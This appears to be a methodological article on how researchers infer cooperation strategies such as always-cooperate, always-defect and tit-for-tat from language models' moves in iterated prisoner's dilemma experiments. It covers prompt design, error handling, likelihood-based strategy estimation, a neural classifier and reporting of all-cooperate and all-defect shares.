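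Fontana and colleagues also used a statistical method that assigned ALLC to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but only when the opponent cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time. A player whose cooperation depends on the opponent isn't unconditional, so the label describes only how these models play with cooperative opponents.

### When the model takes its opponent for ALLC

Moves alone don't show why a model exploits a cooperative partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs, against each of five scripts: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and a random player. The prompt didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

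The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five types the opponent was and the other about which move to make. They used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers to measure its belief and its intended move. Against ALLC, the averages at the end of the reasoning were as follows.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
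|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the opponent is ALLC | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probability of defecting | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In one game the model cooperated for seven rounds, switched to defection in round eight and defected in all 23 rounds that remained. The two averages could rise together without one causing the other, so the researchers also looked at the order of events within each piece of reasoning. Changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, and the difference was largest against ALLC. In a round they examined closely, the model settled on ALLC as the opponent's strategy about halfway through its reasoning, and its probability of defecting jumped within as few as five sentences. This supports the idea that the model defected because it concluded that the opponent would never retaliate, though evidence about order can't establish the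 cause on its own.

Against TFT, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for ALLD, which lowered its score. Its average belief that the opponent was TFT fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Once both sides are defecting, a TFT script makes the same moves as an ALLD script. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, so when those were all mutual defection, the model could no more tell the scripts apart than a researcher could. Reasoning made its play worse, lowering the average probability of the best move against TFT from 0.71 to 0.35.

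Defection against TFT should separate an ALLD player from one that chooses best replies, but a player that has misread its opponent can therefore defect too. By the last ten rounds, this model was defecting with probability at least 0.93 against ALLC, GRIM and the random player. Someone who saw only those rounds would probably label it ALLD, although its earlier moves and changing beliefs show that it was responding to its opponent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one model and note that much larger ones may behave differently.

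### Changing the opponent, or writing the history

An opponent that changes strategy during a game can provide both a cooperative baseline and a provocation. Singh and colleagues used such opponents and also ran a tournament in which language models played against 240 classical strategies. Each tournament game either lasted 50 rounds, a length both players knew, or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. They repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds.

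When a cooperative opponent switched to defection, the models' cooperation immediately fell by around 20 percent and then slowly recovered. An ALLC player wouldn't have reacted, so this counts against unconditional cooperation on average. Some games may still have contained an unconditional cooperator, because a moderate average drop can come from a mixture of players who react strongly and players who don't react.

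The comparison with people is less reliable, partly because only ten took part. Singh and colleagues claim in their abstract that the models rival or surpass human adaptability, but write in their list of contributions that models are worse at adapting. In their results, the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch, and people took 5.4. The payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the rules. Against fixed strategies, the model reportedly cooperated in 81.4 percent of moves and earned 4.25. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 a round, so the figures, if correct, must use another scale or cover different rounds.

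A researcher can also write the history into the prompt instead of running an opponent. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, did this with small open models, asking for a fourth-round move after each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds. This covers situations that self-play would never produce.

The player cooperated in all three rounds in only eight of the 64 histories. The other 56 contain at least one defection of its own, which an ALLC player would make only by mistake. They therefore test the part of the strategy that normally goes unused, and could distinguish ALLC from a strategy that repeats its own last move. But the model may treat the invented moves as evidence of what kind of player it is supposed to be. An average over all 64 histories also gives rare situations the same weight as common ones, so it doesn't predict how often the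 model would defect in a real game.

Any of these designs must be run more than once, because the same model can play differently under the same prompt, and a single game can therefore be misleading. Chojnacki ran 250 games of up to 50 rounds with the model Mixtral 8x7B, set to vary its answers only slightly. Against an opponent that never defected, the model's defection rate was near zero in some games and above 60 percent in others.

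### Length, ending and memory

A known last round makes both unconditional strategies harder to interpret. Backward induction then leads to ALLD, so a model that always defects may only be following that textbook argument. A model that would otherwise always cooperate may defect in the last round, and that one defection is enough to stop its play from matching ALLC exactly. Han and colleagues announced in advance that there would be ten rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) instead varies the ending, with separate treatments called Dice and Finite.

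The ending described in the prompt may also differ from the actual one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told the model that there was a 70 percent chance of another round after each round, but every game lasted thirty rounds. With a true 70 percent chance, only about three games in 100,000 would have lasted that long. A 70 percent chance is also just above the two thirds needed for steady cooperation to be a best reply to TFT.

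Games must also be long enough for the model to learn about its opponent. Against an ALLD script, Llama 2 took about five to ten rounds to settle into defection. Fontana and colleagues point out that entire games in earlier studies were that long. In a ten-round game, the model could therefore spend most of the rounds learning.

The amount of history in the prompt can determine whether a model looks exploitable. When Llama 2 saw all the earlier rounds, it stopped cooperating with the ALLD script, then gradually resumed, cooperating fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round window for their main experiment because they regarded defection as the only logical response to ALLD.

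That choice is reasonable for a study of how well a model can play, but it removes some of the behaviour that a test for ALLC is meant to find. With the longer history, the second half of Llama 2's record would have looked like unconditional cooperation. The other two models showed no such difference. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes the opposite effect in a group of models that often defect when given no history, cooperate most with a window of no more than five rounds, usually two, and cooperate less as the window grows. A fair comparison therefore needs to use the same window for every model, and preferably to repeat the test with other window lengths.

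### Action names and checks of understanding

The words "cooperate" and "defect" imply a judgement, and a model's training data will include many texts about this game that use them. Researchers can use neutral names instead. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* calls the moves L and R, Chojnacki used "green" and "blue", and Han and colleagues used Option A and Option B. Han and colleagues still framed the game as a criminal interrogation, which they suspect made it ambiguous for some models whether cooperating meant helping the accomplice or the authorities.

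The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the game, labels the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", states how many rounds remain and suggests strategies such as tit for tat (TFT), always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD). A model that then plays ALLD may do so because the prompt suggested it. Such a prompt can show how well a model applies known strategies, but it is a poor way to find out which one the model would follow without help.

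Neutral names make it more important to check that the model has understood the payoffs. In every round of three 100-round games, Fontana and colleagues asked questions about the rules, what had happened in particular rounds and the current totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, though Llama 2 did badly on the totals until the researchers added them to the prompt. A model that can't identify which outcome has the highest payoff can't meaningfully be called exploitative or exploitable, but correct answers don't guarantee that a model uses the information when it chooses a move.

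### Replies the program cannot read

A model answers in text, and a program has to turn the answer into a move. If the program used by Han and colleagues couldn't read a reply, it asked the model again, up to two times. After three failures it recorded Option A, which was defection. The target was to record no more than 2 percent of the moves in each collection run this way. Exceeding the target triggered a warning but didn't stop the run. The researchers kept the detailed rates for only one of their six models.

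A 2 percent error affects the share of ALLC more than the cooperation rate. If failures reached the 2 percent limit and occurred at random, 18 percent of ten-move records would contain at least one artificial defection and so could not match ALLC exactly. About a third of games would contain such a move from at least one player, and a partner who saw it might retaliate.

The rule can only lower measured cooperation on the affected move, but it can raise it over the whole game, contrary to what Han and colleagues argue. Suppose a WSLS player defects by accident against an ALLC player and then keeps defecting. If the program can't read one of the ALLC player's replies, it records mutual defection. The WSLS player then returns to cooperation, and both cooperate from there on. It would be safer to mark unreadable moves as missing and report how often they occur for each model.

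### Which option is defection

When the actions have neutral names, the researcher must decide which one counts as cooperation, and a mistake would label an ALLC player as ALLD. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gives these payoffs, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
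| **Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

They describe the numbers as satisfying T = 10 > R = 6 > P = 2 > S = 0, which is the order for rewards, and they call Option A defection. These statements can't both be right. If the numbers are rewards, Option B earns 10 instead of 6 when the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 when the other player chooses B. That makes Option B defection and Option A cooperation, since both players get 6 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B.

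If the numbers are penalties, option A is instead defection, as labelled, because it gives a penalty of 6 rather than 10 in the first case and 0 rather than 2 in the second. The results section of the same paper refers to penalties, which suggests that the label is correct and the stated order is wrong.

The matrix that Huynh and colleagues print for payoffs one tenth as large has another error. The entries for A against B and B against A are swapped, so choosing A against B gives 1 and choosing B against A gives 0. If the numbers are penalties, Option B is better whatever the other player does, and mutual B is better for both players than mutual A. If they are rewards, the same is true of Option A. Either way there is no dilemma, because each player's best move also leads to the better joint outcome. This may be only a printing mistake, but if the models saw these numbers, their choices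 don't measure willingness to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

A coding error of this kind would be hard to notice in the results. A cooperation rate of 70 percent would become 30 percent, which is just as plausible. ALLC would look like ALLD, and ALLD like ALLC. TFT would look like suspicious TFT, because copying works the same way under either label. GRIM would look like a strange strategy that defects until the other player cooperates once, then always cooperates.

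Han and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, use the same baseline numbers but state that these are penalties to minimise. They also checked their labels for cooperation and defection against the recorded scores. A player's success, measured as a low penalty, had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the other player's cooperation. The pair's combined success had a rank correlation of 0.985 with joint cooperation. If they had swapped the labels, the first correlation would have been −0.916.

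The check confirms that the researchers coded the moves consistently with the penalties, but not that the model read the game the same way, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Their Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A model that tried to get the largest number would choose Option B every time, because 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. The log would record it as an ALLC player even though it was following the usual argument for defection.

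## Reading a strategy from a record of play

Once a program has turned a model's replies into moves, the researcher must work out which strategy could have produced them. Suppose a model cooperates in all ten rounds against an opponent that plays C C D C C D D C C C. The table shows the move each strategy requires in each round, given the moves both players actually made in earlier rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Violations |
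|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | |
| **Model** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 0 |
| TFT | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | 3 |
| WSLS | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | 3 |
| GRIM | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 7 |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 10 |

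The opponent defects in rounds 3, 6 and 7. TFT and WSLS require defection in the round after each of these, so the model violates both rules three times. The two rules agree throughout because this model never defects. GRIM requires defection in every round from the fourth on, so the model violates it seven times.

If the opponent had never defected, the same ten moves would fit always cooperate, TFT, GRIM and WSLS equally well, because none of the four would have required a defection.

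A researcher could instead compare the model's moves with the whole sequence each strategy would have played from the start, as Fontana and colleagues describe doing with their random opponents. Against the opponent in the table, this leaves the counts for TFT and GRIM unchanged but raises the count for WSLS from three to six. A WSLS player would have defected in round 4, earned 5 and kept defecting, whereas the table shows what WSLS requires of a player who has just cooperated. Comparing whole sequences can turn one early deviation into many violations, and it is unsuitable for an opponent that reacts to the player. The calculations below therefore count violations round by round.

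### Exact matching and rule distance

Exact matching keeps every strategy that is consistent with the whole record. It returns only ALLC for the game in the table, and four strategies for the game against the steady cooperator. Han and colleagues don't include GRIM in their list, so their method would return three for the second game. They separately count the records that fit one strategy, several or none.

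Execution errors make an exact match hard to achieve. A player who follows ALLC but makes an error in 5 percent of moves has a 60 percent chance of completing ten rounds without an error, and a 0.6 percent chance of completing 100. Longer games give the opponent more opportunities to provoke the player, but they also make exact matches rarer.

Rule distance is a less strict measure. It counts the rounds that violate the nearest rule on the list. If the model in the table had defected in round 10, perhaps because the game was about to end, no rule would match exactly, but ALLC would still be the nearest, with a rule distance of 1.

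A small distance between a record and the nearest rule can be weak evidence that the player follows that rule. Every move violates either ALLC or ALLD, so the two counts always add up to the number of rounds, and a ten-round record is at most five violations from the nearer of them. Adding more rules to the list can reduce the distance further. Over ten rounds, a player who tosses a coin for each move, against an opponent who does the same, averages about 3.3 violations of the nearest of the four rules that Han and colleagues use.

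Han and colleagues' models average between 0.7 violations, for Grok 4.20, and 2.1, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. They divide these averages by ten to estimate how often each model errs, and get rates from 7 to 21 percent. The same calculation would give the coin tosser an error rate of 33 percent, so a rate of 21 percent is closer to random play than to error-free play.

### From a count to a likelihood

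Three violations rule out TFT if players never err, but not if they sometimes do. To weigh the evidence, suppose that a player errs in 5 percent of rounds, independently of what has happened before. If the record violates a rule d times in ten rounds, a player following that rule would make exactly these moves with probability

0.05^d × 0.95^(10 − d).

This probability is the rule's likelihood. The table gives it for both games.

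| Strategy | Violations, opponent defects three times | Likelihood | Violations, opponent never defects | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.00009 | 0 | 0.60 |
| WSLS | 3 | 0.00009 | 0 | 0.60 |
| GRIM | 7 | 7 × 10^−10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ALLD | 10 | 1 × 10^−13 | 10 | 1 × 10^−13 |

Each violation divides a strategy's likelihood by 19 (0.95/0.05). After three violations, ALLC is 6,859 times as likely as TFT or WSLS to produce the record. If all five strategies were equally common, the probability that this player follows ALLC would be 99.97 percent. In the game without defections, it would be 25 percent, the same as for TFT, GRIM and WSLS.

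The result depends on the assumed error rate. At 20 percent, each violation divides the likelihood by only 4, and the probability of ALLC in the provoked game drops to 97 percent. At zero, a single violation rules out a strategy, so only strategies that match every move remain.

The inference also depends on how common each strategy is assumed to be. When the opponent never defects, the cooperative strategies all produce the same moves, so they can be told apart only by this assumption. If TFT players were nine times as common as ALLC players, a player who cooperated throughout such a game would be nine times as likely to be following TFT as ALLC.

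### Estimating shares from many records

The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) uses a collection of records to estimate how common each strategy is, along with the error rate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) use it in an experiment in which 234 people played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or against one another. They trace the method to studies of the repeated game by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) and by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012).

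The researcher first chooses a list of candidate strategies. Let π_k be the unknown share of players who follow strategy k, and γ the probability of an error in any round. If player i made n moves, d of which violate strategy k, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

P_i(k) = (1 − γ)^(n − d) × γ^d.

This is the earlier formula with γ in place of 5 percent. Since nobody knows which strategy the player follows, the method averages the likelihoods, weighted by the shares. It then chooses the shares and the error rate that make all the records together most probable, by maximising

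Σ_i ln( Σ_k π_k P_i(k) ),

where the shares must be non-negative and add up to one.

For example, suppose the list contains only ALLC and TFT, and errors are negligible. Of 100 players, 20 keep cooperating after a defection, 30 retaliate as TFT requires, and 50 always cooperate but never face a defection. The last 50 records fit both strategies perfectly, so they do not affect the estimate. The method estimates the shares from the other 50 records, as 40 percent ALLC and 60 percent TFT, and applies them to all 100 players.

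This is reasonable if players who never faced a defection follow the same mix of strategies as those who did, but in self-play they may not. If a researcher tells some copies of a model to be cooperative and others to be selfish, two cooperative copies paired together may rarely face a defection, and their strategies may differ from those of copies in mixed pairs. If none of the 100 players faced a defection, every division between ALLC and TFT would fit equally well, so any division the software reported would be meaningless.

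Anwar and Georgalos measure how serious this problem is in their own data. Only rounds that come after a defection in the same game can help distinguish the cooperative strategies. When people played GPT-5.2 without being able to chat, these made up 46.5 percent of rounds. When they could exchange messages with it, cooperation rose and the share fell to about 16 percent. Even these figures overstate how many rounds are useful. In the ten-round game above, seven rounds follow a defection, but only three separate ALLC from TFT.

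GPT-5.2's estimated share of GRIM was 7.5 percent without chat, 43 percent with chat before each game and zero with chat before every round. Yet the model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten in all three conditions. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences in the estimates to the histories the model faced, not to a change in the model.

ALLD is easier to detect than ALLC. The other four strategies open with cooperation, so a player's first move is evidence for or against ALLD, whatever the opponent does. Among these five strategies, a set of cooperative games therefore usually supports an estimate of ALLD's share better than an estimate of ALLC's.

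The method also assumes that a player follows one strategy throughout the moves the researcher groups together. Anwar and Georgalos have 30 moves from each person, spread over seven games, and treat them all as following one strategy. A language model that starts each game with no memory of the last may follow a different strategy each time. A researcher can allow for this by treating each game as a separate player, but then has fewer moves from which to identify each strategy.

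Fontana and colleagues use the name SFEM for a different method. They score each record separately, giving every strategy on their list a number between 0 and 1, and then average over records. The scores for different strategies don't have to add up to 1. An ALLC score of 0.8 measures how closely the play resembles ALLC and doesn't mean that 80 percent of the records are ALLC.

### Choosing the list, and what it leaves out

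Anwar and Georgalos use six strategies: the five in the table above and T2, which answers a defection with two rounds of punishment before returning to cooperation. An earlier study with the same payoffs used 24. They keep their list short because short games don't provide enough evidence to tell many strategies apart, and a long list may fit noise in the data. They also tried lists that included a random player and suspicious TFT, and reported the list that scored best on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. This is a sensible way to choose a list, but the reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the list as fixed in advance.

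Most lists of strategies come from research on people. Fontana and colleagues chose strategies that account for more than 75 percent of the play in several human experiments, but these may not describe how a machine plays. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Kasberger and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms sustained cooperation partly through win-shift, lose-shift, a rule that people hardly ever use. A researcher using a list from human studies would probably have missed it.

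When the player's true strategy is not on the list, the estimate favors the listed strategy that best matches the player's moves. Suppose a player defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. Against an opponent who plays C C D C C D D C C C, this player cooperates in every round except the eighth. That record has one violation of ALLC, two of TFT, three of WSLS, six of GRIM and nine of ALLD. With an error rate of 5 percent and the five strategies assumed equally common, the estimated probability that the player follows ALLC is 95 percent, even though the defection was deliberate retaliation.

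The ALLC share can therefore include players who are just slow to retaliate. Adding the more tolerant rule to the list would lower that share even if the data stayed the same, so shares from studies with different lists aren't directly comparable. The ALLD share can likewise include players who cooperate once and then always defect, because they depart from ALLD only once.

GRIM, for example, is not on Han and colleagues' list. A GRIM player facing the same opponent would defect in every round from the fourth on. Its moves would break the WSLS rule twice, ALLD three times, TFT four times and ALLC seven times. The nearest rule on the list would therefore be WSLS, which is usually considered far more forgiving than GRIM.

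A high estimated error rate can be a warning that the list is missing a strategy, because moves that the listed strategies don't explain are counted as errors. It can also mean that players are careless, and SFEM alone isn't enough to determine which. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, the rate was 16.5 percent for people who couldn't chat and 3 percent for the model they were playing. A high rate also weakens every other conclusion, because each violation is weaker evidence against a strategy. At 16.5 percent, a violation divides a strategy's likelihood by about 5, compared with 19 at an error rate of 5 percent.

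Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking players for their strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010), in *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, had people design strategies that would be used to play for them. They found that asking people to do this had a negligible effect on their behaviour. A complete written strategy covers situations that never arise in the game, and because the strategy is used in the game, the player has a reason to write it carefully.

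An ordinary statement of intent is less reliable. Anwar and Georgalos compared what players wrote in the chat with what they did next. In the games with chat before every round, players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did so kept their word 98 percent of the time. Players who had threatened to punish defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner then defected. A researcher who believed these threats would overestimate how many players retaliate.

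### A classifier trained on synthetic play

Another approach is to train a program on records whose strategy is known, then use it to identify the strategy in other records. Han and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Each item combines the outcome of the previous round with the player's current move. The training records come from simulations in which ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS each play ten rounds against random opponents, and they include no play by language models.

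The simulations used error rates of zero, 5, 10 and 20 percent, with 40,320 records for each strategy at each rate. Han and colleagues trained the network on four fifths of the records with error rates of zero and 5 percent. It classified 98.5 percent of the remaining fifth correctly. Its accuracy was highest on ALLD, at 99.5 percent, and lowest on TFT, at 97.4 percent. On records with the error rates left out of training, its accuracy was 93.6 percent at 10 percent errors and 81.1 percent at 20 percent. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

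The figure of 98.5 percent is weaker evidence than it appears. Without errors, a record depends only on the player's strategy and the opponent's first nine moves, so each strategy can produce at most 512 different records. The simulations contain 40,320 error-free records per strategy. When Han and colleagues split the data at random, nearly all the error-free records in the test set must also have appeared in the training set. The results at 10 and 20 percent errors give a better idea of how the network handles unfamiliar records.

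Counting violations of each strategy should also do at least as well as the network on this kind of data. If errors are independent, equally likely in every round and less frequent than correct moves, and if the four strategies are equally common, then the strategy with the fewest violations is always the most probable, and no classifier can beat that choice on average. A language model's departures from a rule may follow some other pattern, such as defecting near the end, and the network might do better or worse than counting on these. Nobody can measure the network's accuracy on a language model's moves, because the true strategy behind them is unknown.

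Han and colleagues use the network only when the rules don't settle the label. If exactly one rule fits a record, that rule is the label. If several fit, the network selects one of them, and if none fits, it can assign any label. An earlier version of the approach, by Huynh and colleagues, relied on the classifier's high-confidence predictions and set the rest aside as possible new kinds of behaviour. This avoids forcing a label onto every record, but the resulting shares describe only play that resembles a textbook strategy.

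### What lies behind the labels

Han and colleagues applied their method to 24,000 records from six models. The table shows how each label came about.

| | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records with this label** | 11,312 | 7,439 | 2,277 | 2,972 |
| **Exactly one rule fits** | 23.6% | 35.6% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| **Several rules fit** | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| **No rule fits** | 39.6% | 64.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

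About 60 percent of records fit none of the four rules. Almost every record labeled TFT or WSLS is among them, so a rise in the share of TFT shows only that more records resemble TFT better than they resemble the other three rules. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances. They consider the labels for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano the weakest, because these models average more than two violations in ten rounds, slightly above the highest error rate used to test the network.

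The ALLC and ALLD labels are better supported, though less than a quarter of the ALLC labels and just over a third of the ALLD labels are exact and unique matches. Whether a match is unique also depends on which strategies are on the list. The list omits suspicious TFT, which would fit every game of constant mutual defection as well as ALLD does.

The ambiguous ALLC labels are a bigger problem. They all come from games in which the player cooperated ten times and the opponent hadn't defected by round nine. The network receives the same ten items for each of these games, so it must give them the same label. ALLC, TFT and WSLS explain them equally well, and the network happened to label them ALLC. The percentages in the table imply that this produced about 4,170 labels, or 17 percent of the collection. If the network had slightly favoured TFT instead, all of these games would have been labelled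 TFT, without any change in how the models played. Reporting the ambiguous records as a separate category would avoid this.

### Measuring responses instead of naming rules

A researcher can also do without labels. For a player who looks back one round, four probabilities describe everything after the opening move. They are the chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, written p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, with the player's own last move first. Han and colleagues convert these into an overall level, which is their average, and three contrasts:

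- response to the partner = (p_CC + p_DC)/2 − (p_CD + p_DD)/2
- repetition of one's own move = (p_CC + p_CD)/2 − (p_DC + p_DD)/2
- interaction = (p_CC + p_DD)/2 − (p_CD + p_DC)/2

The response to the partner is how much more often a player cooperates after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected. Repetition is the same comparison for the player's own last move. The interaction is positive if the player cooperates more often after both players made the same move than after they made different moves, as a player using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) does.

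| Strategy | Level | Response to partner | Repetition | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat own last move | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory-one GRIM | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither ALLC nor ALLD responds to anything, so all three contrasts are zero for both, and they differ only in level. The contrasts are also zero for a player who tosses a coin every round, whose level is 0.5. The three contrasts therefore show whether play depends on the previous round, and the level shows how cooperative it is.

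A single game is rarely enough to calculate all this. In the record at the start of this section, the model cooperated all six times after mutual cooperation and all three times after only the opponent defected. It never defected, so the record provides no information about p_DC or p_DD. Han and colleagues therefore combine many games, covering different prompt languages and payoff sizes. For some of the analysis, they drop any combination of model, language and payoff size in which one of the four outcomes occurred fewer than 30 times, which removes 38 of 250 combinations. Those with almost constant cooperation or defection are the most likely to be dropped, but changing the cutoff or keeping every combination did not alter the main result.

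In all five models in their main analysis, repetition was stronger than the response to the partner.

| Model | Response to partner | Repetition | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The gap is small for Claude Haiku 4.5 and large for the last three models. Four of the five cooperated more after the partner had cooperated, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less.

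Han and colleagues warn against measuring reciprocity by comparing only p_CD and p_DC, a shortcut other researchers often use. The difference p_CD − p_DC equals repetition minus the response to the partner, so strong repetition can hide a real response. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a response of 0.24, but its difference is about 0.05, which would wrongly suggest that the model barely reacts to its partner.

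The repetition scores have a similar weakness, because they combine games played by different kinds of player. Suppose half the records come from ALLC players and half from ALLD players. Each player makes the same move every round, so the combined data give a repetition score of 1. A player whose rule is to repeat its own last move would get the same score, even though no ALLC or ALLD player's moves depend on the previous round.

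This probably explains much of the result for Qwen3. Half of its copies were told to be cooperative and half to be selfish, but the "cooperative" copies cooperated in only 7 percent of rounds, while the "selfish" ones cooperated in 80 percent. If each copy had cooperated at random at the average rate for its instruction, ignoring all earlier moves, the combined repetition score would still be about 0.54, compared with the measured 0.75. Calculating the four probabilities separately for each instruction would remove this part of the effect, though copies with the same instruction may also differ from one game to the next.

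## What the two shares add to a cooperation rate

Estimating strategies requires a list of candidates and, usually, an assumption about errors. Counting the extremes requires neither. Let *a* be the fraction of records in which the player cooperates in every round, *d* the fraction in which it never cooperates, and *m* the average cooperation rate in the remaining records. If every game has the same number of rounds, then

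mean cooperation = *a* + (1 − *a* − *d*)*m*.

Records without cooperation add nothing to the mean, so *d* matters only because it reduces the fraction of records to which *m* applies.

Models that play very differently can have the same mean cooperation rate. Suppose Model A cooperates in every round of half its ten-round games and defects in every round of the rest, so *a* and *d* are both 0.5. Model B tosses a coin in every round. All ten tosses agree in only one game in 512, so its *a* and *d* are close to zero. Both models have an *m* of 0.5. The table shows what a new partner should expect from each model with the usual payoffs, if neither model reacts to its partner.

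| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative moves in ten rounds** | 10 or 0, equally likely | 3 to 7 in 89% of games |
| **Chance of cooperation in round 2 after cooperation in round 1** | 100% | 50% |
| **Total for a partner playing ALLC** | 30 or 0 | 9 to 21 in 89% of games |
| **Average total for a partner playing TFT** | 19.5 | 21.75 |

An ALLC partner averages 15 points a game with either model, but any single game with Model A gives it either 30 or 0. The first round with Model A is enough to predict the other nine, while the first round with Model B doesn't help predict the next. A TFT partner does slightly better with Model B. From round 2 on, it always matches Model A's move, so it gets 3 points a round in half the games and 1 in the other half, an average of 2. With Model B all four outcomes are equally likely, which gives an average of 2.25.

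The formula also helps explain a change in the mean. If a new version of a model cooperates in 60 percent of rounds instead of 50, it may cooperate in every round of more games, defect in every round of fewer games, or cooperate a little more often in its mixed games. These changes would affect a partner differently.

### A corpus of 24,000 records

Han and colleagues give these counts for 12,000 ten-round games, all in self-play. They ran ten games for each combination of six models, ten payoff scales, five languages and four persona pairings. Each game produces two records.

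Multiplying all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, changed the payoff scale but left the strategic problem the same. The penalty to each player for mutual cooperation therefore ranged from 0.02 to 2,000. The prompts were written in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The four pairings covered every combination of the cooperative and selfish instructions, and neither copy saw the other's instructions.

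Each of the six models contributed 4,000 records, and the overall counts include all six. The article's main text covers only five. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is in the supplement because its provider offered it as a preview and other researchers may not be able to test the same version.

Players cooperated in every round of 28.5 percent of records and in no round of 11.1 percent, so about 40 percent of records were at one of the two extremes. The mean cooperation rate was 0.590, so the formula gives an *m* of about 0.50 for the remaining records. If every move had been an independent draw with a 59 percent chance of cooperation, about 0.5 percent of records would have been at the extremes. Han and colleagues instead compare the data with an even spread over the eleven possible rates from 0 to 1, which would put 18.2 percent there.

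Two models can have similar mean cooperation rates but play differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean rate of 0.415 and Qwen3 235B-A22B had one of 0.435, but only 8.6 percent of Claude's records were all cooperation or all defection, compared with 60.4 percent of Qwen's. Claude's most common result was two cooperative moves in ten.

Researchers should publish *a* and *d* separately, because the mean and the combined share don't determine either one. With a mean of 0.435 and 60.4 percent of records at the extremes, *a* could be anything from about 8 to 40 percent, depending on how often the model cooperated in its mixed games. A model near the lower end would defect in every round of just over half its games, while one near the upper end would have about twice as many games of constant cooperation as of constant defection.

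### The case for counting these two

The counts are useful mainly because anyone can check them. They involve no trained classifier, assumed error rate or choice of strategies, so two researchers with the same moves will get the same answer. Someone who has never heard of WSLS can also understand a statement like "It cooperated in every round of 28 percent of games."

The two shares also show how much a model's behaviour varies from one game to the next, as in the comparison between Claude and Qwen. Someone choosing a model for repeated dealings with a partner might reasonably prefer one that cooperates moderately in every game to one that cooperates fully in some games and not at all in others.

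Finally, the unconditional strategies are more often an exact match for actual play than TFT and WSLS are. Of the four candidate rules, about 2,670 records in this corpus fit only ALLC, and about 2,660 fit only ALLD. About 120 fit only TFT, and about 70 fit only WSLS. A count of exact TFT players would therefore describe almost none of the data.

ALLC and ALLD have this advantage partly because the test makes them easier to match. They make the same move every time, so a model that settles on one move matches one of them perfectly without following any rule about its partner. Matching TFT or WSLS requires the right response to each change in the partner's play, and one wrong move breaks the match. The high counts show that constant play is common, but models may play that way for reasons that have little to do with an unconditional strategy.

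### Cooperation that nobody tested

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, for example, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in ten-round games, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so *a* was 100 percent.

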